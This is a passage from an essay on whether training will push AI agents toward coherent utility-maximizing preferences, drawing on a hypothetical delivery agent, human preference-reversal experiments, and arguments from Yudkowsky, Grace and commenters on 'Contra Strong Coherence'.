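Correction could produce a single utility function, though it wouldn't have to. Suppose developers scored the delivery agent on its total time and fuel over thousands of jobs. If the agent traded time against fuel at different rates under two wordings, it would waste some of one or the other, and training would tend to bring the rates together.

Another possibility is that the agent keeps stable but incomplete preferences. It might take any route that is better on both time and fuel and leave the remaining choices to a dispatcher, without incurring a sure loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers could deliberately build such systems as tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but can't be represented by a utility function.

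The agent could also end up fixing only some of its inconsistencies. It might learn to ignore whether its instructions mention customers or costs first, while its rates still changed with some other detail that had never caused a noticeable loss. One commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* expects something close to this. The commenter thinks agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about, but won't want to become maximizers of a single utility function, because their existing preferences would oppose the changes required.

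The human experiments look most like patching to me. People who lost money on long shots learned to price them lower, while people who traded without being exploited kept reversing their preferences. But this is a guess, since nobody has shown how far the learning spreads.

A thoroughly patched agent would also be hard to tell apart from a maximizer. If it had a patch for every inconsistency people could think of that left it worse off, we couldn't predict any of its mistakes in advance, and Yudkowsky's conclusion would be true of it, even though there would be no single utility function behind its choices. The difference would matter in situations unlike any in its training, where a maximizer would keep its usual tradeoff rates and a patched agent might not.

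Some inconsistencies should survive any amount of correction. Yudkowsky allows for inconsistencies that don't make the agent worse off. Some context effects may also remain because they make the best use of poor information, and removing those would make the agent's choices worse.

### People were never optimized against these losses

Defenders of collapse can best reply that people were never under strong pressure to avoid this kind of loss. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and raised children. Hardly any of them met a trader who asked them to price two lotteries and then offered to swap one for the other, and those who did probably lost very little.

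Another commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* adds that humans are the first species to build an industrial civilization and have had almost no time to adapt to it. The commenter suggests that people might have become properly coherent with another million years or two, but that building a more coherent successor turned out to be quicker. Grace similarly concedes that well-designed computers have already done things that took people hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so slow progress in humans is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could change.

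The experiments fit this reply quite well. Reversals survived in markets where they cost people little, and they declined within a single session when experimenters made every one expensive. Surprisingly little pressure was needed. The human evidence therefore doesn't refute the claim that strong optimization against such losses would remove the reversals.

But this reply also weakens the claim that capability itself brings coherence. If people could become capable enough to build industrial civilization without much pressure against reversals, then an AI might also become very capable without it. Whether the AI's preferences collapse to a single utility would depend on whether its training penalized inconsistency. If a developer rewards an agent for good choices in one task and accurate prices in another, and never compares the two, the training puts no particular pressure on the agent to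 make them consistent.
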